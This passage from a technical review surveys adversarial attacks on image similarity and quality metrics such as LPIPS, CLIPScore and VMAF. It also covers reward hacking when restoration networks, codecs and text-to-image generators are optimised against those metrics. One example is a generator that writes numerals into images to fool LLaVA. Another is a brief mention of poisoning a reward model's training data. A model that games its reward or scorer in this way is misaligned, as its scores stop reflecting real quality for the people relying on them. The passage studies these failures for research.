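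Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were invisible and report no test with viewers. Checking by eye is reasonable for the iterated attack, which made very small changes, but less so for the one-pixel attack. In one of their examples, the root-mean-square error over a 64-by-64-pixel patch is 1.38 brightness steps. If only one pixel changed, its colour values must have moved by about 88 steps each, which an attentive viewer might notice.

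These attacks worsen a good image's score. The researchers also did the reverse, changing the less similar image so that the metric ranked it as more similar. This second attack is more like what a developer would do by accident when training a network to reduce a measured distance.

### Transfer between similarity metrics

To test whether an attack on one metric also fools others, Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS and ran other metrics on the resulting images. They used a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. It reversed 4,658 of the 11,303 rankings that LPIPS had got right. They then discarded every case where they could see a change, leaving 2,726.

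The warped images reversed 2% to 10% of the correct rankings made by five traditional metrics, including L2 and SSIM, and 3% to 31% of those made by the learned metrics. PIM was the most affected, although its developers had trained it on neighbouring video frames and found that it tolerated small shifts. ST-LPIPS, which Ghildyal and Liu had designed earlier to tolerate such shifts, flipped on only 4% of triplets.

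Adding ten gradient steps to the warped images made them transfer better. The combined attack reversed 28% of rankings by LPIPS with VGG, up from 6% for warping alone, and twenty steps raised this to 43%. An attack aimed directly at the VGG version reversed 88%, so two metrics that share a design and training data but use different backbones share only some of their weaknesses.

A metric that is easy to attack directly can still resist attacks designed against another metric. Direct iterated attacks almost always succeeded against WaDIQaM-FR, but the combined attack with ten gradient steps reversed only 7% of its rankings. A developer who tested WaDIQaM-FR only on images made to fool LPIPS would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

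### A more accurate metric that is easier to attack

DreamSim, a similarity metric from 2023, joins the image vectors of three large pretrained networks: CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DINO, which learns from images without captions. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their joined vectors. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim and its three components on NIGHT, a dataset of human similarity judgements. They changed only the original image, not the two versions it is compared with, which affects both distances at once.

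Their budget limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for these networks, a total of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness step per colour value.

| Metric | Accuracy without attack | Total change 0.5 | Total change 1.0 | Total change 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
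| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% |

DreamSim was the most accurate of the four on unaltered images, but it lost accuracy faster under attack than OpenCLIP or DINO. This may be because an attacker can concentrate on the component whose output is easiest to change, in this case CLIP. Combining scorers may therefore give little protection if an attacker can use the gradient of the combined score.

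The researchers also attacked the image vectors directly, without using any comparison. For each of 500 photographs, they looked for a change of total size 1.0 that moved DreamSim's vector as far as possible. The average distance between a photograph and its attacked copy was about 0.6, similar to the distances DreamSim gives to pictures of different things.

### Raising CLIPScore for one prompt

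CLIPScore measures how well an image fits a prompt, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two. Developers use it to evaluate generators and sometimes as a reward, although it wasn't trained on people's choices between images. PickScore uses almost the same formula with fine-tuned weights.

*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) includes a direct attack on CLIPScore with a budget of only 2/255. The test used photographs paired with descriptions of a desired edit. Good edits from Imagic, a text-guided image editor, scored 0.303 on average. The unedited photographs scored 0.274 and pure noise scored 0.203.

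The attack raised the average score of the unedited photographs to 0.355 and that of the noise to 0.304. Noise could therefore score as high as a successful edit, and an unedited photograph could score higher. When the attack was used to lower the scores of Imagic's edits, their average fell to 0.205, about the level of unattacked noise. These results are for one small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, but with a budget of only 2/255, the attack moved scores across almost the whole range between a useless image and a good one.

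CLIPScore can also rise when a picture becomes visibly worse. In the same study, mixing some random noise into Imagic's pictures raised their scores.

### One image for many prompts

An attacker can also look for a single image that CLIP matches to many unrelated prompts. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, did this by raising the lowest score over a set of prompts $C$:

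$$\max_x \; \min_{c \in C}\; s(x,c)$$

where $s(x,c)$ is CLIP's cosine similarity. Using the minimum instead of the average prevents the search from settling on an image that fits a few prompts very well and ignores the others.

The first experiment used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An image optimised from random noise showed nothing recognisable but scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten. Another, optimised from an existing picture and kept within 15/255 of it, scored between 0.45 and 0.49.

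The team then targeted 25 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The image made from noise scored higher than 99.9% of the real photographs in those categories and 87% of those in the 975 categories the search had not used. Further tests with groups of related labels, such as kinds of dog, suggest that an image made for some prompts also scores well on prompts with similar meanings.

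Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap between CLIP's image and text vectors. A well-matched picture and caption usually score only about 0.3 out of 1, so unnatural images can score higher. When the team shifted the two sets of vectors towards each other, the image made from noise outscored only 3.2% of photographs in the target categories. But a new image optimised against the shifted model still outscored 63.2% of them, so the gap can explain only part of the weakness.

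Making one image fit many prompts takes a larger change than raising its score for one. Freiberger and colleagues got poor results with changes limited to 10/255 or less, and their images at 15/255 had visible unnatural patterns. The CLIPScore attack needed only 2/255 because it targeted one prompt at a time. Reward fine-tuning also scores each image against its own prompt, so the CLIPScore attack is the closer comparison.

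One of the team's methods needed no gradient from CLIP. An evolutionary algorithm searched for compressed representations that the decoder of Stable Diffusion V1 would turn into high-scoring images. Over 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, it found an image that scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the ten titles, higher than every real painting. Training without the scorer's gradient, as in policy-gradient fine-tuning, therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure. However, the search skipped the diffusion process, which would normally keep the output close to realistic pictures.

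*FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later strengthened these attacks, adding a term that evens out the scores across prompts and another that keeps pixel values within a set range. The paper reports an average CLIPScore improvement of 42.7% on the painting titles. It also reports that the images keep their visual quality, but limiting the range of pixel values doesn't keep an image close to its starting point. Converting the attacked images to greyscale sharply reduced their scores, which suggests that much of the gain came from fine patterns of colour.

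Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) attacked image search in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They averaged the vectors of 100 random captions and changed an image by at most 16/255 so that its vector pointed towards that average. In a test with 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, one such image was the top result for more than 21,000 captions. No unaltered image was the top result for more than 102.

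### What this implies for preference reward models

No published study appears to have systematically attacked PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward or the LAION aesthetic predictor and reported the gains at fixed perturbation budgets. Most of the evidence about these scorers is therefore indirect.

The inference is strongest for the LAION predictor, which is only a weighted sum of the entries in CLIP's vector. If $E(x)$ is that vector, scaled to length 1, then

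$$\text{LAION score} = w\cdot E(x) + b, \qquad \text{CLIPScore} = t_c\cdot E(x)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fixed numbers learned from ratings and $t_c$ is the scaled vector for the prompt. An attack on either score has to move $E(x)$ in a chosen direction, and only the direction differs. Freiberger and colleagues attacked ViT-L/14, the same size of CLIP that the LAION predictor uses. The vector of their image made within 15/255 had a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the vector of the picture they started from. An attacker who can move the vector that far can probably also move it along $w$, though the size of the gain in aesthetic score remains unmeasured.

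Developers built PickScore and HPSv2 by fine-tuning a larger CLIP encoder on ordinary generated images. Those images did not include adversarial perturbations, so there is little reason to expect the fine-tuning to remove the weakness. But it does change the gradients, so a perturbation that raises PickScore may have a much smaller effect on HPSv2. This happened between the two versions of LPIPS, although those differed more than PickScore and HPSv2 do.

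The case is weaker for ImageReward, which adds a small network to BLIP. Freiberger and colleagues also fooled BLIP with a single image for many prompts, but they attacked its image-text matching, which is not what ImageReward outputs.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) is one of two studies that come close to a direct test. Kim and Sim measured how far HPSv2's score drops after a small change to the image against the score's gradient. They used this quantity, which they call reward sharpness, to study reward hacking during training, not to find how far an attacker could raise the score.

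*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examines a method that follows PickScore's gradient to improve one generated image at a time. Over 30 steps, the method added unnatural noise to textured areas. The paper likens such images to adversarial examples. But the noise was visible and the search had no fixed perturbation budget, so the result doesn't show how much an invisible change could raise PickScore.

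*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that an attacker can also shift a reward model's preferences by poisoning a small share of the training data.

### Larger and newer scorers

More accurate scorers are not reliably harder to fool. In Ghildyal and Liu's transfer tests, learned metrics matched human judgement better than traditional ones on average but were less robust. DreamSim shows the same pattern when compared with its own components. DISTS is a partial exception because it was both accurate and fairly resistant to gradient attacks.

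Size alone doesn't seem to help much either. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found that attacks with a budget of 4/255 reduced the accuracy of both ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14 to 0.0%. The two encoders came from different training runs, and because both failed completely, the result doesn't show whether one would resist weaker attacks better than the other. Robust versions such as R-CLIP, R-LPIPS and LipSim do much better, but their developers designed or trained them specifically to resist attacks.

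Newer image-text models have similar weaknesses. Freiberger and colleagues fooled BLIP and SigLIP, a later alternative to CLIP. A CLIP model with an older type of image encoder was somewhat less vulnerable than one with a transformer encoder.

Multimodal language models are also vulnerable when they judge image quality. Wang, Pang and colleagues reported in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (June 2026) that small perturbations raised the models' scores under six quality protocols. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward build on models of this type but are further trained on human preferences, and it is unknown how much that training changes their resistance.

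## Images and restoration networks optimised to raise a metric

Developers of photo-enhancement and compression software often follow a metric's gradient, as attackers do, but they want the picture to look better. They either optimise one image at a time or train a network that processes every image. In both cases, the result depends heavily on which images the optimisation can easily reach.

### One photograph, three searches

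Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, tried three ways of improving a damaged photograph $x_0$ by raising its score on a no-reference metric $f$. The first looks for the pixel values with the highest score:

$$\max_x\; f(x)$$

The search uses the photograph only as its starting point. When the metric was LIQE, the search distorted textures and colours and made the picture look worse.

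The second search adds a penalty for moving away from the photograph:

$$\min_x\; D(x,x_0) - \lambda f(x)$$

Here $D$ is a distance between images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score. The team chose a loose distance so that new detail could appear. It compares the two images after shrinking them by a factor of 32 in each direction, from 512 by 512 pixels to 16 by 16. Even with the best $\lambda$, the search altered the photograph invisibly, producing an adversarial example that looked no better. As $\lambda$ increased further, visible damage appeared and grew until the result matched that of the first search. This outcome is not surprising, because the formula closely resembles the one that the same group used in 2022 to attack quality metrics.

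The third search keeps both terms but, instead of the pixels, adjusts the diffusion latent $z$, the starting noise of a diffusion model $G$:

$$\min_z\; D(G(z),x_0) - \lambda f(G(z))$$

This time the photograph visibly improved, although the metric was still LIQE.

To start from a given photograph, the team needed the noise vector that produces it. Ordinary diffusion sampling is only approximately reversible, because undoing a step requires the network's noise estimate for the image before that step, which is not yet known. The team used EDICT, which keeps two copies of the image and updates each one with a noise estimate computed from the other. Each update leaves the other copy unchanged, so EDICT can recompute the same estimate and undo the step exactly.

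The generator was Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a ControlNet, an added network that uses the photograph to guide generation. All the weights stayed fixed, and the search took at most 40 steps.

### Why the latent search behaves differently

The latent search still uses the pixel gradient $\nabla_x f$ that an attacker would follow. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $G$ with respect to the noise. For the score term, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the noise by $\eta J^\top \nabla_x f$, so to a first approximation the picture changes by

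$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x f$$

A search over pixels would move along $\nabla_x f$ itself. Multiplying by $JJ^\top$ strengthens the parts of that direction that the generator can produce with a small change in the noise, and weakens the rest. A generator trained on pictures can easily alter fur or the sharpness of an edge, but faint, meaningless patterns of dots are much harder for it to produce.

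The generator makes such patterns harder to reach but does not rule them all out. EDICT's mapping is one-to-one, so every image in Stable Diffusion's compressed format, including any adversarial one, corresponds to some noise vector. The decoder that turns this format into pixels may be unable to produce some patterns, but otherwise the protection comes from starting at a real photograph and stopping after a few steps.

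The ControlNet also contributed to the improvement. It had learned from pairs of low-quality and high-quality images, so it already contained information about how to repair a photograph. Without it, the same search produced over-smoothed, cartoon-like pictures with invented content.

The team applied the method, with an improved version of LIQE as the metric, to pictures that existing programs had already enlarged, brightened or restored. Viewers preferred the new versions to the starting pictures in 77% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the task. In choosing the ten pairs for each task, the team favoured those whose two versions differed most, so these figures may overstate the typical benefit.

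### Accuracy and usefulness as a target

Zhang and colleagues then compared eight no-reference metrics by using each one to guide the same latent search, starting from 500 photographs with realistic damage. For each of the 28 pairs of metrics, they selected 20 photographs, favouring those on which the two metrics had produced the most different results. Each of the 25 participants made all 560 comparisons, choosing the better-looking of two results without knowing which metric had guided each one.

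The table compares the metrics' ranking as optimisation targets with their accuracy. Accuracy is the rank correlation with people's ratings on SPAQ, a set of smartphone photographs that none of the metrics had been trained on. A one-point lead in the viewers' scores means that viewers would prefer that metric's result 75% of the time.

| Metric | Correlation with ratings | Rank by correlation | Viewers' score when optimised | Rank when optimised |
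|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIQE | 0.881 | 1 | 1.220 | 1 |
| CLIPIQA+ | 0.855 | 2 | −0.812 | 6 |
| MUSIQ | 0.853 | 3 | 1.088 | 2 |
| UNIQUE | 0.838 | 4 | 0.870 | 3 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.827 | 5 | −0.886 | 7 |
| DBCNN | 0.789 | 6 | 0.294 | 5 |
| HyperIQA | 0.776 | 7 | 0.433 | 4 |
| NIQE | 0.706 | 8 | −2.218 | 8 |

The two rankings agree at the top and the bottom, and their rank correlation is 0.62, so a metric's accuracy only partly predicts its usefulness as a target. CLIPIQA+ is the clearest exception. It ranks second on accuracy, barely ahead of MUSIQ but well ahead of DBCNN and HyperIQA, yet the search produced better pictures with either of the latter two as its target.

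Zhang and colleagues suggest that some metrics reach their accuracy through shortcuts, cues that happen to correlate with quality in the rated datasets, and that optimisation would expose these. That explanation fits CLIPIQA+ less well, because the usual problem with optimising for it was that the photograph barely changed. This was an advantage when the photograph was already good and a disadvantage when it was poor. CLIPIQA+ adapts CLIP by learning only the text descriptions, while LIQE retrains CLIP's weights, and the team thinks the frozen weights limit what CLIPIQA+ can learn about quality.

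The study also used the same $\lambda$ and step size for every metric. Under these settings, a metric whose score responds weakly to changes in the noise would change the image less, even if it measures quality well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking applies to this procedure. Another set-up could change it.

UNIQUE came third, although it was the least stable of the four metrics in the group's 2022 attack, where invisible changes reversed its ranking of images. A metric that is easy to fool by altering pixels can still guide a search well when the images come from a generator that rarely produces those alterations.

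The team used these findings to design a better optimisation target, MS-LIQE, which combines LIQE's retrained CLIP with MUSIQ's processing of an image at several sizes. In comparisons using 20 photographs each, viewers preferred images produced using MS-LIQE to those produced using LIQE 76.4% of the time, and to those produced using MUSIQ 78.6% of the time.

### Searching for the starting noise of a text-to-image model

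A text-to-image model allows the same kind of search without a photograph. For a prompt $c$, the ReNO method of Eyring and colleagues looks for the starting noise $z$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(G(z,c),c) + K(z), \qquad K(z) = (d-1)\log\lVert z\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The first term adds up the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore. The second term keeps the length of the noise vector, which has $d$ entries, close to the length typical of random noise. Setting its derivative to zero gives a best length of $\sqrt{d-1}$. This term restricts only the length, so a noise vector can satisfy it and still contain a pattern that would almost never appear in random noise.

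ReNO uses generators that make a picture in a single step, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through dozens of denoising steps. In one demonstration, Eyring and colleagues replaced the scorers with a reward for a single colour. The car changed colour first, then the background began to change too, but the picture did not become a plain block of colour.

The choice of scorers changed what improved. With the generator SD-Turbo, optimising CLIPScore alone raised the accuracy of colours named in the prompt from 0.55 to 0.66, as measured by a separate question-answering model, but lowered the LAION aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. Optimising all four scorers together raised colour accuracy to 0.78 and the aesthetic score to 5.70. Paid online workers preferred the optimised pictures to SD-Turbo's ordinary ones in up to 77% of comparisons, although Eyring and colleagues caution that such ratings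 can be noisy.

ReNO therefore raised the scores and improved the pictures. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a similar, earlier method called DNO, which adjusts the noise added at every denoising step as well as the starting noise. When they asked for a picture of a fly and optimised the score from an aesthetic predictor, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it.

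An aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it doesn't penalise an image for leaving out the fly. The team also rewarded darkness, and DNO turned a scene that should have contained a white cat almost completely black. A black image gets the highest possible darkness reward, so this failure doesn't require a flaw in a learned scorer. But DNO also produced oversaturated colours and lost detail when it optimised PickScore and HPSv2, which do take the prompt into account.

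DNO already limits how unusual the noise may become. Zhai and colleagues argue that such limits cannot be enough, because even a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different picture. Their own method, MIRA, penalises changes in the distribution of pictures instead:

$$\max_z\; f(G(z,c),c) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid z,c)\,\Vert\,p(x\mid z_0,c)\big)$$

The last term measures how far the distribution of pictures produced from the optimised noise $z$ has moved from the distribution produced from the original noise $z_0$. Computing it exactly is impractical, so MIRA approximates it from the diffusion model's outputs during denoising.

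By this approximate measure, DNO's pictures drifted steadily and MIRA's hardly drifted, partly because MIRA is designed to minimise the same quantity. A separate measure of distance from 900 of the generator's ordinary pictures gave 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO. In a study with 100 people, participants preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's 80.3% of the time, even though MIRA reached lower aesthetic scores.

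The preference was much weaker, at 55.75%, when the team used a newer generator, SDXL, and optimised HPSv2. HPSv2 takes the prompt as input, which may keep the image closer to it, but the generator and the prompts also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the reason. MIRA also beat ReNO, by 63.35%, on a one-step version of SDXL.

### What a generative prior removes and what it leaves

A generative prior is a model's tendency to produce images like those it learned from. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the prior removed the texture and colour damage caused by the pixel search and allowed the score to rise through visible repairs, but it did not make LIQE more robust.

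The prior did not prevent other errors. When MUSIQ guided the latent search on a photograph of an animal, unnaturally thick hairs appeared along the edge of its tail. A photograph might contain such detail, but the animal did not have those hairs. When the team dropped the distance term and optimised the score alone, the picture still improved, but its overall colours shifted away from the original. Optimising for NIQE added visible distortions to a photograph that had needed little repair.

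A prior favours plausible pictures, but a plausible picture can still fail to match its reference. Staying faithful to the photograph required the distance term and the ControlNet, and DNO's missing fly shows that the same mismatch can occur when the reference is a prompt. Strong optimisation can also make pictures less plausible, as DNO's oversaturated pictures show. These searches leave the generator's weights, the source of the prior, unchanged, but fine-tuning alters them.

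### Super-resolution networks trained on no-reference metrics

Video super-resolution networks enlarge low-resolution video and fill in the missing detail. Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024), in *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, took three such networks and first trained each one to match the original frames pixel by pixel. They then continued the training with a metric added to the loss:

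$$L = L_{\text{pixel}} - w f$$

where $w$ was 0.005 for most metrics. As in direct reward fine-tuning, the metric's gradient flows back into the network's weights. The pixel term still ties each output frame to a real one, which a text-to-image generator doesn't have.

The researchers tested seven no-reference metrics on 165 short clips. Most metrics rose when the network trained on them, HyperIQA by as much as 83%. The learned full-reference metrics LPIPS and PieAPP got worse, with the measured distance from the original frames growing by up to 111%. The results were nearly the same for all three networks.

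Training the network to raise its DBCNN, NIMA, MDTVSFA or MANIQA score left coloured dots in the images, and MANIQA also produced green dotted edges and shapes like eyes. Training with HyperIQA blurred the images. Kashkarov and colleagues likened the faint noise and artificial patterns to those that adversarial attacks produce. The network learned to produce such patterns even though nobody had designed an attack and the pixel term in the loss discouraged any departure from the original.

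Only PaQ-2-PiQ and CLIP-IQA left no patterns. The researchers attribute PaQ-2-PiQ's result to its weight of 0.00005, a hundredth of the others' weight. But the weights also compensate for the metrics' different scales, so a small weight alone doesn't prove that a metric had little influence. They offer no explanation for CLIP-IQA. It had resisted iterated gradient attacks best in the comparison by Antsiferova and colleagues, which fits its result here, but MDTVSFA came second in that comparison and still left dots. CLIP-IQA is also the basis of CLIPIQA+, which barely altered photographs in the latent search. A weak influence on the picture could explain both results, though it would look like a strength here and a fault in the latent search.

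When the researchers added LPIPS to the loss, none of the no-reference metrics worsened LPIPS or PieAPP scores, and the patterns faded for every metric except NIMA. The PieAPP result is stronger evidence because the networks were not trained on PieAPP. LPIPS can help because it compares the output with the original frame, so dots absent from the original increase the distance. NIMA's patterns remained even when the researchers also added CLIP-IQA.

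Two older metrics, PSNR (which measures pixel error) and SSIM, barely changed when the patterns appeared, so a developer who checked only these would miss the damage. Kashkarov and colleagues recommend watching LPIPS instead. A sharp worsening in LPIPS is a warning sign for a network that isn't trained on it, and an unusually small improvement is a warning sign for one that is.

They concluded that the artefacts cancel out the benefit of training on no-reference metrics. They collected no viewer ratings, so the evidence for visible damage comes from their own inspection and the full-reference metrics. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would prefer the networks trained with both LPIPS and a no-reference metric to those trained on LPIPS alone.

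### Full-reference metrics as training targets

A metric that compares an image with the original can still be a poor training target. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) first tested 17 such metrics by starting from random noise or a compressed copy and adjusting the image to reduce each metric's distance to the original. All 17 scores improved greatly, but only some metrics recovered the original, including MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales) and DISTS. Many of the others produced a picture that looked worse than the starting one.

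A metric that reduces images to a smaller set of features discards information, so it can give two different images the same features. The distance between them is then zero even if one is visibly damaged, and optimising the metric does not favour the undamaged one. MS-SSIM and DISTS keep enough information to avoid this.

The team then used 11 metrics to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing images. They first trained each of the 44 networks to reduce the mean absolute error (the average difference in pixel values), then continued training it on its assigned metric. In 43 cases, the network trained on a metric scored better on it than the other ten networks for the same task, so the optimisation worked as intended. Twenty-five people compared the results on 20 test images, with the original in view.

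For removing noise, viewers preferred the results of networks optimised for MS-SSIM and mean absolute error. For the other three tasks, they preferred those optimised for LPIPS and DISTS. Many of the more elaborate metrics gave worse results than mean absolute error, the simplest of the eleven, and MS-SSIM was never better than it by a statistically significant margin. The ranking was based on viewers' votes, though Ding and colleagues had designed DISTS themselves.

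These results were hard to predict from standard benchmarks. In the team's own implementation, VSI had a rank correlation of 0.889 with people's ratings of the colour images in TID2013, a widely used collection of distorted images, compared with 0.670 for LPIPS. Yet training on VSI left conspicuous ripples beside edges, while LPIPS was among the best training targets.

The faults could often be traced to a metric's design, and Ding and colleagues matched several of them:

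| Metric | Typical fault after training | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, MS-SSIM | Blur | When several sharp answers are possible, something like their average is the safest choice |
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Ripples beside edges | They rely heavily on the strength of local brightness changes |
| MAD | White dots | It compares summary statistics that many unnatural patterns also satisfy |
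| VIF | Excessive contrast | It can reward contrast greater than the original's |

Ding and colleagues compare these pictures to a less familiar type of adversarial example, in which the picture changes a great deal and looks much worse but still gets a good score from the metric. NIMA showed the same weakness when its scores changed little under heavy noise. Training can turn this weakness into a systematic fault because the loss does not penalise the damage.

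### Video encoders tuned to VMAF

Commercial pressure to raise a metric is strongest in video compression, where companies publish comparisons of encoders. Many of these comparisons use VMAF, a full-reference metric from Netflix that combines several simpler measures of detail and motion into a score from 0 to 100. Sharpening a video or increasing its contrast can raise its VMAF score even though both make the video less like the original.

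Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a memo from Netflix, traces this to two of VMAF's components. One of them is VIF. It treats each small patch of the processed image as the original patch multiplied by a gain $g$, plus noise. For a single patch, VIF is

$$\frac{\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g^2\sigma^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}$$

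where $\sigma^2$ measures the detail in the original patch, $\sigma_v^2$ the noise added by processing, and $\sigma_n^2$ the noise in human vision. For a full image, VIF adds up the top and the bottom over all patches before dividing. An exact copy has $g=1$ and $\sigma_v^2=0$, so its value is 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 gives $g=1.5$ without adding noise, and the value rises above 1.

This property can be useful, because viewers often like moderate sharpening. But Li reports that these operations still raise VMAF scores when developers overuse them. On one test frame, without VMAF's usual cap of 100, the original scored 97.4 against itself. A sharpened copy scored 112.0, and a copy whose contrast was changed by histogram equalisation scored 144.0.

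Google added a mode to libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, that processes the video to raise VMAF before compressing it. Most of the apparent gain in compression came from altering the picture. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) cites the libaom developers' figures, in which processing the video first made files 37.91% smaller at the same VMAF score, while allocating bits more carefully made them only 4.69% smaller.

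In response, Netflix released VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which caps $g$ at 1 and limits the other component similarly. Li found that, on one frame compressed with libaom, the special mode raised ordinary VMAF from 95.1 to 104.8 but lowered VMAF NEG from 93.4 to 87.7. The reversal shows how much of the gain came from enhancement, but not which version of the frame viewers would prefer, since VMAF NEG excludes even enhancement that people like.

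Outside researchers had already described, in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), colour and contrast changes that raise VMAF without lowering SSIM. They noted that competitors could use these changes to cheat in encoder comparisons. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues tuned the settings of ordinary processing tools and raised VMAF by up to 218.8% and VMAF NEG by up to 23.6%, so the cap reduced the problem without removing it. In their tests with viewers, most of the methods left visual quality unchanged or made it worse.

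Developers still tune encoders for VMAF. StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* reports that another AV1 encoder has added a mode that sharpens video in ways known to raise VMAF, without running the metric. Netflix, by contrast, has made the no-enhancement-gain mode the new default in VMAF v1, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of Netflix's announcement. Fora Soft, a video software company, dates the release of the VMAF v1 models to June 2026.

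The cap was meant to stop sharpening, but gradient-based training can find other weaknesses. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) worked with three neural networks that compress still images. In each, an encoder turns the image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. The team trained either the encoder or the decoder to raise VMAF NEG, kept the other fixed, and held file sizes nearly constant. The table gives VMAF NEG for the brightness channel and PSNR in decibels. A higher PSNR means less pixel error.

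| Network | Part trained | VMAF NEG before | VMAF NEG after | PSNR before | PSNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | Encoder | 79.78 | 82.83 | 31.55 | 29.22 |
| Cheng2020 | Decoder | 79.78 | 85.10 | 31.55 | 13.86 |
| Mbt2018 | Encoder | 78.75 | 82.48 | 31.68 | 29.94 |
| Mbt2018 | Decoder | 78.75 | 82.03 | 31.68 | 20.91 |
| TCM | Encoder | 87.23 | 89.37 | 35.20 | 31.91 |
| TCM | Decoder | 87.23 | 89.88 | 35.20 | 13.61 |

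The fall in PSNR for Cheng2020's decoder corresponds to a rise in typical pixel error from about 7 to roughly 52 brightness steps out of 255. Horizontal lines and ripples covered its pictures. The other two decoders produced fine checkerboard patterns.

Training the encoder did far less damage, and for Mbt2018 it even reached a higher VMAF NEG score than training the decoder. This is probably because the picture still came from a fixed decoder that had learned to rebuild ordinary images, which limited the search much as the frozen diffusion model did for Zhang and colleagues. The decoder's last layers, which are closest to the pixels, were the most easily corrupted. Training only the final block of Cheng2020's decoder, with about 10,000 parameters, cut PSNR to 23.49 in one pass through the data, while training only the first block cut it to 30.93.

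A small share of other metrics in the loss prevented the collapse. When Fingscheidt and colleagues gave VMAF NEG 80% of the weight and split the rest equally between squared pixel error and MS-SSIM, Cheng2020's decoder kept a PSNR of 31.09 and still reached a VMAF NEG score of 81.82. They ran no formal study with viewers. From looking at the decoders' pictures themselves, they judged training on VMAF NEG alone to be the worst choice, but they couldn't pick the best of the other losses.

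## Text-to-image generators fine-tuned on aesthetic and preference scores

A text-to-image generator works from a prompt that many different images could satisfy, whereas a restoration network or a video encoder has an original image to stay close to. Training the generator on a score can therefore change colour, style and content, and comparing pixels cannot show whether those changes made the images worse.

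### The first experiments

Researchers noticed such changes in 2023, as soon as they began training generators on scores. Black and colleagues used DDPO, their policy-gradient method, to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 for higher scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The reward did not penalize changes of style, and the generator shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. It probably shifted in that direction because most of the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are artworks.

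In other runs, LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The prompts asked for animals doing unlikely things, such as a dolphin riding a bike. The pictures came to match the prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became cartoon-like or artistic. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator may have fallen back on what it had learned before fine-tuning, since pictures of animals doing everyday human activities are usually cartoons. They also suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case the generator was exploiting the scorer. The exploitation was clearer when the prompts asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write text resembling the number into the picture, which fooled LLaVA even when the number of animals was wrong.

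Clark and colleagues trained with the reward's gradient and found that HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less like photographs. A longer run on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score improved the generator. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. But it also filled some pictures with detail when the prompt asked for a simpler style.

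Their benchmark results also show that scorers can reward largely different changes even when they share a backbone, so a gain on one may transfer only weakly to another. Stable Diffusion v1.4 averaged 0.2695 on HPSv2. Training it on HPSv2 itself, through only the last denoising step, raised the average to 0.3467. Training it the same way on PickScore raised the average to 0.2875, less than a quarter of that gain.

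### Janus-Pro trained on different rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic comparison of rewards. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens instead of by removing noise. They used reinforcement learning, which relies on the reward scores but not their gradients. They planned for each run to make three passes through the data, or about 3,000 steps.

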